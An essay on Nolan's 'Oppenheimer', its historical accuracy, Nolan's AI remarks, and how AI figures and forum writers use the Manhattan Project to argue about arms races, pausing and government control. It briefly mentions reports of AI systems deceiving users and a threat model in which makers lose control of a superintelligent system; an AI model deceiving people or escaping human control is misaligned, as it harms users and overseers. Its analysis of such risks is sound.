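# Christopher Nolan's "Oppenheimer" and the "Oppenheimer moment" in AI

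## What happens in Nolan's film, and what has he said about AI?

Christopher Nolan wrote and directed *Oppenheimer* (2023), a three-hour film about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. It opened on 21 July 2023, took more than $950 million worldwide and won seven Academy Awards, including best picture. No AI appears in the film, but it came out less than eight months after ChatGPT, while Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike partly over AI. People who build, fund and criticise AI systems soon began to read it as a story about AI developers. The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" caught on as a name for the point when the makers of a powerful technology face their responsibility for what it may do.

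### The history

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a uranium nucleus can split in two. Splitting releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei, and physicists soon saw that a fast enough chain reaction would make a bomb far stronger than any chemical explosive. Many of the best physicists had fled the Nazis. They knew that Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, had stayed behind, and they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help, began in August 1942. General Leslie Groves, who soon took charge, chose Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the weapons. Work there started in earnest in April 1943. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity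 test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July (Aspen Center for Physics, 2023). The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on 14 August. The two bombs killed as many as 200,000 people.

After the war Oppenheimer backed international control of atomic energy, so that countries would not have to race one another to build bombs. He helped draft the American plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the version that reached the United Nations and tested its own bomb in 1949. Oppenheimer then argued against building the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that works by fusing nuclei. This made him enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who would soon chair the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear work. According to Greenberg and Tuquero (2023), who fact-checked the film for PolitiFact, Strauss told President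 Eisenhower in May 1953 that Oppenheimer could not be trusted because of his communist sympathies. The following year a panel heard the case and found "no evidence of disloyalty", but the commission took away his security clearance, which ended his role in government. Mecklin (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project scientists, argues that the real reason was his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The US energy secretary vacated the decision in December 2022, more than half a century after Oppenheimer's death.

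### Five scenes

Nolan adapted *American Prometheus*, the Pulitzer-winning biography by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin, and told most of it from Oppenheimer's point of view. Even the stage directions are in the first person. In Scrite's *Gadget* (2023), a copy of the shooting script titled with the bomb's nickname, the young Oppenheimer's movements read "I HURRY across the quad". Other scenes, in black and white, follow Strauss at the 1959 Senate hearing that cost him a cabinet post. Griffith (2023), in *A Manhattan Project historian comments on 'Oppenheimer'*, pointed out a drawback of the film's viewpoint: when a colleague back from Japan shows slides of the destruction, the audience sees only Oppenheimer's face. The film spends three hours with the man who made the weapon while hardly showing its victims, which may be part of why people who make things for a living took to it.

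Five scenes from the film come up often in writing about AI. In the most quoted one, Groves has heard that the physicist Enrico Fermi is taking bets on atmospheric ignition, a feared runaway reaction in which an atomic explosion would set the whole atmosphere on fire. Groves asks whether pressing the button could destroy the world. Oppenheimer says that three years of research suggest it won't and that the chances are "near zero". He asks what Groves wants from theory alone, and Groves answers, "Zero would be nice."

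Edward Teller did raise this worry, and Hans Bethe's calculations answered it, as the film shows. But Griffith thinks Nolan overemphasizes the debate. Nolan also invented an earlier scene in which Oppenheimer takes the problem to Albert Einstein. Griffith remarks that the subject was outside Einstein's field and that the conversation would have been a serious breach of security. Greenberg and Tuquero report that Oppenheimer actually consulted the physicist Arthur Compton, and that Nolan told the *New York Times* he had substituted Einstein because audiences know him. Nolan emphasized the danger deliberately, since it was what drew him to the subject. He told Mecklin that the scientists could not fully rule out the end of all life and "went ahead anyway", and he called it the most dramatic situation in history.

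In the second scene, set after Hitler's death, a group of Los Alamos scientists meet to discuss whether the work should go on, since the greatest danger to mankind may now be the bomb rather than the enemy. Oppenheimer walks in and replies that Japan is still fighting, and that people won't fear the weapon until they understand it and won't understand it until it has been used. He promises that a peace based on cooperation between nations will follow. The most likely model for the scene is a meeting that Robert Wilson, who led the laboratory's research division, called to discuss what "the gadget" would mean for civilisation. Wilson's meeting seems to have taken place some months earlier, before Germany fell, so Nolan probably moved it to the point when the question was most pressing. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Wilson describes Oppenheimer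 as unwilling to discuss the morality of the bomb with him at all, whereas the film's Oppenheimer is much more forthcoming.

The film also shows Oppenheimer's visit to President Truman in the Oval Office on 25 October 1945. Truman asks when the Soviets will have a bomb. Oppenheimer does not know, and Truman says "never". When Oppenheimer says he feels he has blood on his hands, Truman retorts that he himself dropped the bomb, and he mutters about a "crybaby" as Oppenheimer leaves. Physics Today judges the scene largely accurate. The insult is authentic too, but Griffith places it in a letter Truman wrote to Dean Acheson almost a year later, and adds that accounts of the "blood" exchange have changed over time. Whatever the exact words, Oppenheimer feels partly guilty for the bombing, and Truman rejects the idea that the guilt is his.

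The 1954 security hearing runs through the film and is the part that keeps closest to the record. The US Energy Department released the full transcript in 2014, so Nolan could take dialogue directly from it. Government counsel presses Oppenheimer on why he objected morally to the hydrogen bomb but not to bombing Hiroshima, and he replies that his scruples came once he saw that the country would use any weapon it had. Greenberg and Tuquero confirm the ugliest parts, including Strauss's access to FBI wiretaps of Oppenheimer's calls with his own lawyers. They find more embellishment in the revenge plot. In the film, the Oppenheimer affair brings Strauss down in 1959, but senators also objected to a botched power-plant contract and his habit of keeping secrets from them.

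Nolan waits until the film's last minutes to reveal what Oppenheimer and Einstein said to each other beside a pond in Princeton in 1947. Strauss watched them from a distance and has believed ever since that they were talking about him, but Oppenheimer was reminding Einstein of the old fear that a chain reaction might destroy the world. "I believe we did," he says, meaning that they had started one. The physical fear had proved groundless, and the chain reaction he means is the arms race, in which each side builds faster because it fears that the other will get there first. The scene states the film's thesis most plainly but has the least archival support. No such conversation is on record, though Greenberg and Tuquero think it consistent with what both men believed.

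### Nolan on AI

Nolan gave Mecklin a long interview in mid-May 2023, two months before the film's release, and AI did not come up. "I don't make films to send a message," he said; he had made this one because the story fascinated him. He called Oppenheimer "the ultimate Rorschach test" and said that anyone who finds simple answers in the story is ignoring parts of it. A little later he acknowledged that he did want to remind people of the "unique and extraordinary danger" of nuclear weapons. He was especially afraid of the way politicians had begun to talk about small tactical weapons as if using them might be acceptable.

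Nolan discussed AI while publicizing the film, and what he told *WIRED* in June 2023 about responsibility has remained the core of his view. Thiessen's *Christopher Nolan Reveals His Thoughts On The Dangers Of AI* reports that he saw the greatest threat in the "abdication of responsibility". His example was the word "algorithm". A company sets up a system that ranks, recommends or refuses, and when the results do harm it blames the algorithm, as if nobody had chosen it, tuned it and profited from it. AI provides the same excuse on a larger scale. The more people believe that AI is all-powerful, the easier it becomes for those who deploy it to say that the outcome was beyond their control.

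Many writers on AI risk fear a system that acts against its makers' wishes, whereas Nolan fears that talk of such a system will let its makers escape blame. A person can hold both views, because someone who releases a thing she cannot control is still responsible for it, and arguably has more to answer for than someone whose product works as designed. But on Nolan's account, describing AI as a kind of god, even a menacing one, already helps the companies. A researcher who believes that advanced AI may escape control would have to reply that the description might be accurate, and that it would be irresponsible to keep quiet about it for fear of giving the companies an excuse.

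He took the theme to New York the next month, at a preview screening that a caption in Inquirer Entertainment's *'Oppenheimer' a warning to world on AI, says director Christopher Nolan* (2023) dates to 15 July, the eve of the Trinity anniversary. Chuck Todd, then the host of the political programme *Meet the Press*, moderated the discussion. He asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer as the understanding of quantum physics advanced, and Nolan brought up AI in his answer. He said that the leading researchers in the field "literally refer to this right now as their 'Oppenheimer Moment'", as Weiss quotes him in *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"*. He said they were going back to the physicist's story to ask what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended consequences. Todd then asked whether the powerful people in Silicon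 Valley truly understood the implications of AI. "They say that they do," Nolan replied, and he thought that was helpful because it at least made the matter part of the conversation.

That is thin evidence for such a widely used phrase. Nolan named none of these researchers, either then or on the radio a few weeks later, and his remark shows only that some people in the field had talked to him in these terms. He is also guarded in his second answer, where he credits Silicon Valley with saying the right thing but leaves open whether anyone means it.

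Nolan spoke more bluntly when he returned to accountability later that evening. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'* quotes him on executives who had spent fifteen years "bandying words like algorithm" without knowing what one is. He found this terrifying when applied to AI, because he expected AI systems eventually to be used in defence and to control nuclear weapons. If people then treated the AI as a separate entity from whoever built and used it, he said, "we're doomed". He connected this to the strikes, in which studios and unions were fighting over how to pay and protect people as technology changed. Nolan, a member of the Writers Guild, thought the same principle applied in both cases, that whoever innovates has to stay accountable. He did not oppose the tools themselves. Weiss reports that he called AI a powerful instrument for visual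 effects, and SlashFilm quotes him from the *WIRED* interview as wanting "to use technology for what it's best for", such as painting out the safety wires after a stunt.

In the week of the film's release, the *Inquirer* ran an AFP story in which Nolan, in Paris, insisted that the tale of the bomb is a "warning" to a world grappling with AI. He had been more careful at the New York panel, where he spoke of "a cautionary tale" without easy answers. These remarks fit fairly well with his not making films to send a message, because his purpose in making the film was separate from the lesson he later saw in it. He began the script long before ChatGPT, and the danger he told Mecklin he wanted to restate was nuclear. The AI reading came later, from researchers by his account, and he took it up readily. Nolan therefore did not make a film about AI, though he thinks AI developers should learn from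 it.

Nolan also distinguished the danger of AI from that of nuclear weapons. In August 2023 he was a guest on *Fresh Air*, an interview programme on American public radio. According to the transcript at WFDD, a member station, he and the host discussed how little the bomb's makers understood about fallout; years later, Teller was still proposing to dig canals with hydrogen bombs. Nolan was frightened that such half-understanding "is going on today", and said AI was the case he had talked about most on the press tour. He argued that theory takes scientists only so far, and that the real knowledge comes from trying the thing out in the world. Yet later in the programme he called nuclear weapons "singular in their ability to instantly destroy life on Earth". He also worried that people can stay afraid of only one threat at a time, and so forget the older danger while it still exists. He had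 told the *New York Times*, in words that Criterion's *Christopher Nolan's Oppenheimer* repeats, that Oppenheimer "gave the world the power to destroy itself", and that nobody had done that before. Nolan was therefore comparing the positions of the people who make the two technologies, not claiming that AI is as dangerous as the bomb.

In a November interview for *The Atlantic*, *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology*, Andersen (2023) suggested that Nolan had been drawn to Oppenheimer because he was himself conflicted about technology. Nolan deflected, saying that a lot of people feel that conflict and that it is "inherently dramatic". He answered as a storyteller, much as he had with Mecklin in May.

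Nolan's new film, *The Odyssey*, opened in July 2026. *Risky Business*, an essay from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes it as a sequel of sorts to *Oppenheimer*, in which Odysseus, who devised the Trojan horse, faces his guilt in a way that Nolan never had Oppenheimer do. On 14 July, on a podcast with the French journalist Hugo Travers, Nolan called AI "a Trojan horse that everyone knows the Greeks are inside", according to Dawn Images' *Christopher Nolan says AI is a 'Trojan horse'* (2026). The Trojans took their horse for a gift, but Nolan thought people in 2026 could see what AI was, and he spoke with approval of young audiences who were rejecting AI-generated content.

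## Who in AI invokes Oppenheimer, and what do they use him to argue?

Nolan never named the researchers who had told him about their "Oppenheimer moment". But several people in and around AI have invoked Oppenheimer under their own names, some before the film came out. They disagree about what lessons to draw from him, and two of them quote the same sentence of his to argue opposite points.

### "Technically sweet"

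Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems. In spring 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the harm AI might do, as Metz reported in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*. Hinton told the *New York Times* that when people used to ask how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer, saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. He no longer says that. A *Washington Post* analysis that July, which News India Times reprinted as *The world reckons with a new 'Oppenheimer moment'*, presented the line as Hinton's justification for his work without mentioning that he had stopped using it.

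Oppenheimer used the phrase "technically sweet" at his 1954 security hearing to explain why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he wrote the main report of a scientific committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against developing it. He also signed an annex saying that such a bomb "should never be produced". In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he admits to government counsel that the annex opposed the programme outright, not only a rushed version of it. His doubts were partly technical, and he wrote in 1949 that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work. By 1951 physicists had found a design that clearly would, and his opposition faded. He told the hearing that people go ahead with something technically sweet and argue about what to do with it "only after you have had your technical success", as had happened with the atomic bomb. He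 said he could hardly imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee had known what it knew two years later.

This supports the idea that the appeal of discovery leads scientists to set aside their doubts. A better design cannot answer a moral objection, yet it seems to have been enough to quiet Oppenheimer's. But he was defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so it suited him to appear persuaded by good physics. The phrase also explains less about the atomic bomb than he suggested. Hardly any scientists challenged that project before Germany's defeat, probably more because they feared a German bomb than because they found the problem appealing.

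Hinton's own case is not a clean example either. Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, reports that he left Google partly because he was 75 and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Some of his doubts therefore came after most of the work. Ricker quotes a second excuse from him, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". This differs from Oppenheimer's thought, because a scientist can resist a temptation, but one who believes he is replaceable will think that resisting changes nothing. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) rejects this fatalism and takes the Manhattan Project to show that scientists have considerable influence and, with it, a heavy responsibility.

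### Altman's mixed feelings

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared his company with the Manhattan Project in the summer of 2019, four years before Nolan's film. Microsoft had agreed days earlier to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which then had fewer than a hundred employees. Over dinner with a *New York Times* reporter, Altman called the bomb programme a "project on the scale of OpenAI" and "the level of ambition we aspire to" (profile reprinted in the NZ Herald, 2023). He paraphrased Oppenheimer as believing that "technology happens because it is possible", and pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. He also wondered whether he was doing something good, "or really bad".

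Hinton's favourite Oppenheimer line describes a weakness, and he later reconsidered it. Altman's presents the technology as inevitable, which is a more comfortable view for someone building it because it would mean that nobody could have prevented the technology by refusing to work on it.

When the film came out, Altman wrote on Twitter that he had hoped it would "inspire a generation of kids to be physicists", but that it "really missed the mark on that". He thought *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about Facebook's founding, had managed this for startup founders. Andrej Karpathy, then also at OpenAI, had hoped for an "Avengers of Science". Vice's *The People Building AI with 'Existential Risk' Are Really Not Getting 'Oppenheimer'* called Altman's complaint a grotesque misreading, given what the bomb did to people and how bleak *The Social Network* is. That is a little hard on him, since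 he was wishing for a different film and may well be right that a bleak film about founders made some viewers want to become one. But it was odd for him to want *Oppenheimer* to inspire physicists when, two months earlier, he had signed a statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside nuclear war.

That September, Weil (2023) profiled Altman for *New York* magazine in *The Oppenheimer of Our Age*. The magazine, not Altman, chose the name. He told the magazine that he had "so much sympathy" for the idea that something like OpenAI is "supposed to be a government project", a remark that Fortune (2023) repeated.

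Altman's best-known comparison comes from the 23 July 2025 episode of This Past Weekend, the comedian Theo Von's podcast. In the transcript of *#599* (2025), Von asks about reports that AI systems deceive their users. Altman replies that there are moments when scientists look at their creation and ask "what have we done?", with the Trinity test perhaps the most iconic example. He says people working on AI have that feeling "in a very deep way". He then offers a less dramatic comparison, saying he expects AI to be like the transistor, a discovery that changed nearly everything and that people now hardly think about.

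Press coverage made Altman's remarks sound more alarming than they were. The headline of Windows Central's *Sam Altman is afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation* quotes him as saying "The Manhattan Project feels very fast, like there are no adults in the room", but he never said that sentence. When Von asked about the pace of AI, Altman said that the last few months had felt very fast. He mentioned adults much later, when he recalled assuming as a child that somebody always had a plan. TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* says that he compared GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release, to the Manhattan Project, but his Trinity comparison was about people who work on AI in general. He had brought up GPT-5 earlier in the conversation, because it had answered an emailed question that he didn't quite understand and he had momentarily felt "useless" beside it. TechRadar was also sceptical,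 perhaps rightly, of an executive who sounds frightened just before a launch.

By September 2026 Altman was talking about the strain more plainly. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying "You get used to anything", and reports his view that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. His comparisons convey the scale of the work and some dread of it, but they don't commit him to a position on whether OpenAI should speed up, slow down or hand itself over to the government.

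### Karp's case for building

Alex Karp (2023), by contrast, argued in *Our Oppenheimer Moment* that the United States should go ahead with AI weapons. The essay appeared in the *New York Times* four days after the film opened. Karp runs Palantir, whose software American and allied forces use for work such as selecting targets.

He quotes the same remark as Hinton, but as evidence that Oppenheimer "had a bias toward action and inquiry", which sounds like praise. He also quotes Oppenheimer's later statement that the physicists "have known sin", and he accepts that fears about AI are "not unjustified". He wants firm limits on AI programs' ability to connect themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. But he thinks halting development would be a mistake because America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". He draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist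 who studied threats and bargaining, for the idea that the power to hurt is bargaining power, so a country without a credible threat of force will negotiate badly.

Karp then criticizes Silicon Valley engineers. Google employees protested in 2018 against a Pentagon contract, which the company did not renew, and Microsoft employees objected to an army contract the following year. Karp thinks such people owe a debt to the country that made their fortunes possible. He ends with the 1939 letter in which Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb, and he calls for equally swift action on AI.

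The essay also had a chart comparing the yields of nuclear bombs with the sizes of AI models. Vice read it as matching 50,000 kilotons of explosive to 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Fifty thousand kilotons is roughly the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961. A bomb's yield measures the energy it releases, which gives a fair idea of how much it can destroy, but a model's parameter count doesn't measure how much harm it can do. Almost any two fast-growing quantities will look alike on a chart if someone picks suitable scales.

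Vice grouped Karp with Altman and Karpathy as people who "only see the great, and none of the terrible". The charge of missing the film's point doesn't quite fit Karp, who never mentions the film and does admit the danger. A stronger objection is that he takes 1939, when Germany really might have been ahead, as his model for action and says nothing about the arms race that Oppenheimer later tried to prevent. Kai Bird, who co-wrote the biography behind the film, drew the opposite lesson that same month. He was backing a Senate bill to ban AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and the News India Times reprint quotes him saying that humanity had missed its chance to avoid a nuclear arms race and "must forestall the AI arms race".

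Jeremy Ashkenas, the graphics director of the *Times*'s opinion section, recommended Karp's essay to subscribers but said he disagreed with it. Ashkenas (2023), in *Not everyone is against A.I. weapons research. Here's why*, wrote that people should not build AI weapons and should seek agreement with their adversaries not to. But he found it hard to imagine Karp's view losing unless there was credible evidence that China, Russia and others would stay out of the race. Karp's argument also depends on what those countries would do, and he simply asserts that they won't stay out. Karp has since written a book along these lines, which The Nation (2025) criticised as support for "a new global technological arms race". He had already written in 2023 that the race had begun.

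### Who gets to decide

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Erik Torenberg (2026) asks who should control the weapon if Karp is right that somebody will build it. The essay appeared on 16 March on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and defence companies. He was responding to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute came to a head on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

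Torenberg begins with the film's Oval Office scene and observes that everyone in the story assumes governments will decide how to use the bomb. He didn't leave the cinema thinking the tragedy was that Truman had access to it.

He then asks the reader to imagine being Truman in mid-1945, facing a terrible invasion of Japan. In this version the bomb belongs to the McBombalds Corporation, a venture-backed company that sells fast food and weapons and, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation. Its chief executive, Oppenheimer, has two bombs ready but will not let the president use them on Japanese cities. He offers a demonstration in an uninhabited place, or a bomb with a kill switch that disarms it near people. McBombalds would keep its own arsenal and the power to override the switch, and Oppenheimer assures the president that he and his colleagues can be trusted.

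Torenberg writes that the world is already in that position if AI is what Anthropic believes it is. He attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the belief that AI is "akin to a nuclear weapon", though he doesn't quote Amodei and adds that the matter is more complicated. He admits that the right answer to the McBombalds question isn't obvious and that the US government won't always be the most responsible steward. But he thinks that anyone who objects to the government having that power has to explain why somebody else deserves it.

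This is a good argument against a company that wants to be both the maker of a superweapon and an ordinary private business. The more seriously Anthropic takes its own warnings, the harder it is to treat its terms of use as a private matter.

It doesn't follow that a government may demand any lawful use. McBombalds is the only company with a bomb, so its refusal amounts to a veto over how the country fights the war. The Pentagon could go to Anthropic's competitors, and Torenberg writes that others may have such a system or soon will. Turning down a contract does not give a supplier control of public policy. Anthropic's two conditions were also far narrower than a kill switch that only the company can override. "Lawful" is a weak limit on a new technology, because legislators have not yet considered much of what it makes possible. If elected government should decide, Congress can write the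 limits, which is different from one department insisting on any use that Congress has not yet forbidden.

The Truman scene also helps Torenberg less than he suggests. Truman tells Oppenheimer who bears the guilt for dropping the bomb, not that a scientist must build whatever the president wants on any terms. When Truman later overruled Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb, the government kept its authority without denying Oppenheimer the right to object.

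The argument also depends on AI being a weapon, as Torenberg concedes with the word "if". If Claude is closer to general-purpose software, it is quite common for a seller to restrict its use. AI does seem to be a weapon when an army uses it as one, whatever other customers do with it. But even then, the danger can count in Anthropic's favour. A company that thinks its system is too unreliable to fire without a human is warning the buyer about a defect, and the buyer would be unwise to treat the warning as a grab for power.

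Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, also finds the idea of a private Oppenheimer absurd, but wants the government to restrain the companies. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, a newsletter of 18 September, Galloway (2026) asked whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise money from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. Congress ruled that out in 1946 by giving the Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly on the material for bombs, and it did not let private companies run reactors under licence until 1954.

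Galloway complains mainly that a few people take the profits from AI and leave the public with the risks. He criticises founders who discover the peril "after vesting their way to billionaire status", though this is unfair to Altman, at least, who was already voicing his worries over dinner in 2019. Galloway wants the work to continue under regulation that keeps the benefits, and he praises an AI model that, he reports, helped the Cleveland Clinic cut its death rate from sepsis by 41%. The example rather weakens his own question, since nuclear warheads have no medical use.

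### Flattery and advertising

Other critics suspect that talk of danger is good for business. Vice argued in 2023 that if investors, politicians and generals came to think of advances in AI as similar to nuclear weapons, "it would be very good for the CEOs". The science writer Philip Ball argued more broadly in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026) that the technology companies have cultivated a "myth of super-smart men" whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding. He says the companies imply that AI is dangerous because it is the product of their special genius.

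Ball is attacking talk of extinction in general, but his criticism fits the Oppenheimer comparison well. Nolan's Oppenheimer is brilliant, tormented and at the centre of history, so an executive who compares himself to him takes on his stature as well as his guilt.

Money explains the use of the Oppenheimer comparison better for some speakers than for others. Karp acknowledged that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" but said its interests and the country's were "fundamentally aligned", a view one would expect him to hold. Altman said in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI and drew a salary of about $65,000. His mentor Paul Graham, asked in effect why Altman would do work that didn't make him richer, suggested that Altman probably had enough money already, or that "he likes power".

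Hinton is the hardest case for these critics because he left the industry to give his warning. He had already done well out of AI. Fortune (2024) reports that Google bought his company for $44 million, and he then worked at Google for ten years. But it is difficult to see what he gains from telling people that the work may have been a mistake. Ball would answer that money is beside the point, and that journalists defer to people like Hinton because they assume that whoever builds a technology knows best what it will do. Ball is right that building a system and foreseeing its effects are different skills, which is a reason to check Hinton's argument but doesn't justify dismissing it as publicity.

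Vice also thought that ChatGPT, a "word calculator", should not be compared to the bomb. That was easier to argue in 2023 than in 2026, when Torenberg could point to how the latest AI tools might affect a war. By then the comparison had also become awkward for the companies it was supposed to advertise. Galloway used it to call for regulation, and Torenberg used Anthropic's own belief in the danger to argue that the company should not set the terms for the government's use of its product.

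## What does the Manhattan Project teach about racing and about quitting?

Karp held up the 1939 letter to Roosevelt as a model of swift action. Many people who worry about AI risk read it as a warning, because Germany, the rival that Einstein and Szilard feared, never made a serious attempt to build a bomb. They have argued about this mostly on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated the dangers of AI since 2009, and the EA Forum, the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

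### A race against nobody

According to Haydn Belfield's EA Forum essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Germany considered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb but rejected it in June 1942, two months before the Manhattan Project began. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The arms industry also needed the materials and workers for other things. In addition, Heisenberg could not guarantee that a fission explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, a fear at the centre of Nolan's film.

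The Americans did not know this, and the scientists had good reason to be afraid. But in late 1944 Allied intelligence officers, following the armies into Strasbourg, found German physicists' papers that showed how little the Germans had achieved. Los Alamos did not slow down then, or the following May, when Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team, was the only scientist to resign because the German threat had gone. In the film, Oppenheimer answers the doubters by pointing to Japan. Japan had no serious bomb programme either, so the weapon's purpose had changed from deterring a German bomb to attacking a country that could not retaliate with a bomb of its own.

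Belfield's second case is Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In the late 1950s Ellsberg worked at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, and believed he was helping to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest, and thousands later in the decade. A new intelligence estimate then put the number at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Ellsberg concluded that he and his colleagues had spent years "countering an illusory threat" and had made the world more dangerous. The government classified the new estimate above top secret, which helped the myth of the "missile gap" persist, and kept building missiles.

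Belfield fears that people who work on AI safety will one day talk themselves into a similar race against China. A project that took the same share of US GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak, 0.4%, would have cost about $84 billion a year when he wrote. He advises them to find out whether the rival is really racing, to be wary when someone invokes secrecy, and to remember that governments cannot run such projects without willing experts.

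The best reply in the comments is that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the work, and that calling the project a mistake may be hindsight. Belfield largely agrees, at least about 1939 to 1942. Another commenter objects that he picked two cases that suit him. That is also fair, since governments underestimate their rivals too. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build a bomb, and it took four years. Belfield replied that he meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to establish how often such mistakes happen.

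His cases are stronger evidence about stopping than about starting. In 1944 and again in 1961, the people in charge learned that the threat they had prepared for did not exist, and both times the work went on. By then thousands of people's jobs, budgets and reputations depended on it, and people had found new uses for the weapon. A government that starts an AI sprint should probably not count on being able to stop if China turns out not to be racing.

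### Would a delay have mattered?

In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who later joined OpenAI, doubts that slowing down achieves much in the long run. Reading Richard Rhodes's history of the project, he was struck by how much of its cost came from haste. The project took $2 billion, almost 1% of a year's GDP, and more than 100,000 people. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent 15,000 tons of silver for the electrical equipment. Whenever the managers had to choose between three approaches, they tried all three at once in case two failed. Other countries later built bombs for far less.

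Barak infers that the cost of reaching an advance falls exponentially with time, so an invention that was once impossible becomes inevitable. He thinks that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. He expects the same of AI, where a pause would let competitors catch up with one another but would not much change what they could eventually build.

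Belfield thinks that the scientists brought the bomb forward by perhaps ten years and that those years may have mattered a great deal. He asks what would have happened if nobody had built one until after Stalin died in March 1953, when international control might have had better prospects. Nobody can test either guess, but Belfield's position is closer to Barak's than it looks. Barak also writes that nothing preordained a world with thousands of missiles on alert, or one in which only nine countries have the bomb, and that the first movers' choices mattered a lot. If so, a delay can matter even if the technology is inevitable, because it can change who moves first and the politics at the time.

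A commenter also challenged Barak's remark that people will apparently build any weapon they can, listing several that states have mostly not pursued, including various bioweapons and hydrogen bombs larger than any yet built. Bioweapons are a mixed example, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then ran the largest bioweapons programme in history. It did so partly because it wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating, so this was another race with no competitor.

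Barak's account of the Soviet atomic bomb also supports Belfield on secrecy. Physicists abroad noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing and guessed why, and Soviet spies supplied details that, on Rhodes's estimate, saved the Soviets about two years. Stalin had approved a project in 1942, but he massively increased its resources only after seeing what the bomb did to Hiroshima. The United States had built the bomb because it wrongly believed it was in a race, and by using it helped to start one. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a LessWrong post about Rhodes's sequel on the hydrogen bomb, finds more parallels with AI in the US-Soviet race, because by then there were two competitors and each expected the technology to give the other the upper hand.

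### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department owns Los Alamos, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the military case in 2024, arguing that superintelligence would give whoever had it "complete dominance", so the United States had to build it before China did.

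*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts that premise and argues that it defeats the plan. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and governments know it, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival, much as the United States would see a Chinese one. China could try to steal the work, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project, or attack the data centres before the project was finished. Better security against theft would make an attack more tempting. The United States would be safe from both only if China had not noticed what was at stake, if the project could be hidden despite needing enormous amounts of power and computing, or if China thought it was winning. In the first case there would be no race to win, and the third implies a race so close that neither side could spare any time for safety.

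Two dangers would remain even without a war. First, the makers of a system strong enough to overpower every army could lose control of it, which would be catastrophic. A decisive advantage seems to require a sudden leap in ability, and that would leave them hardly any time to learn how to control the system. Second, if they did keep control, a handful of officials or executives would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think American democracy might not survive that, even though the usual reason for wanting to win is to defend democracy.

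They conclude that the two countries face what game theorists call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because 10 is better than 2, but a country that expects its rival to race should race too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. With these numbers, holding back has the higher expected value whenever the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine.

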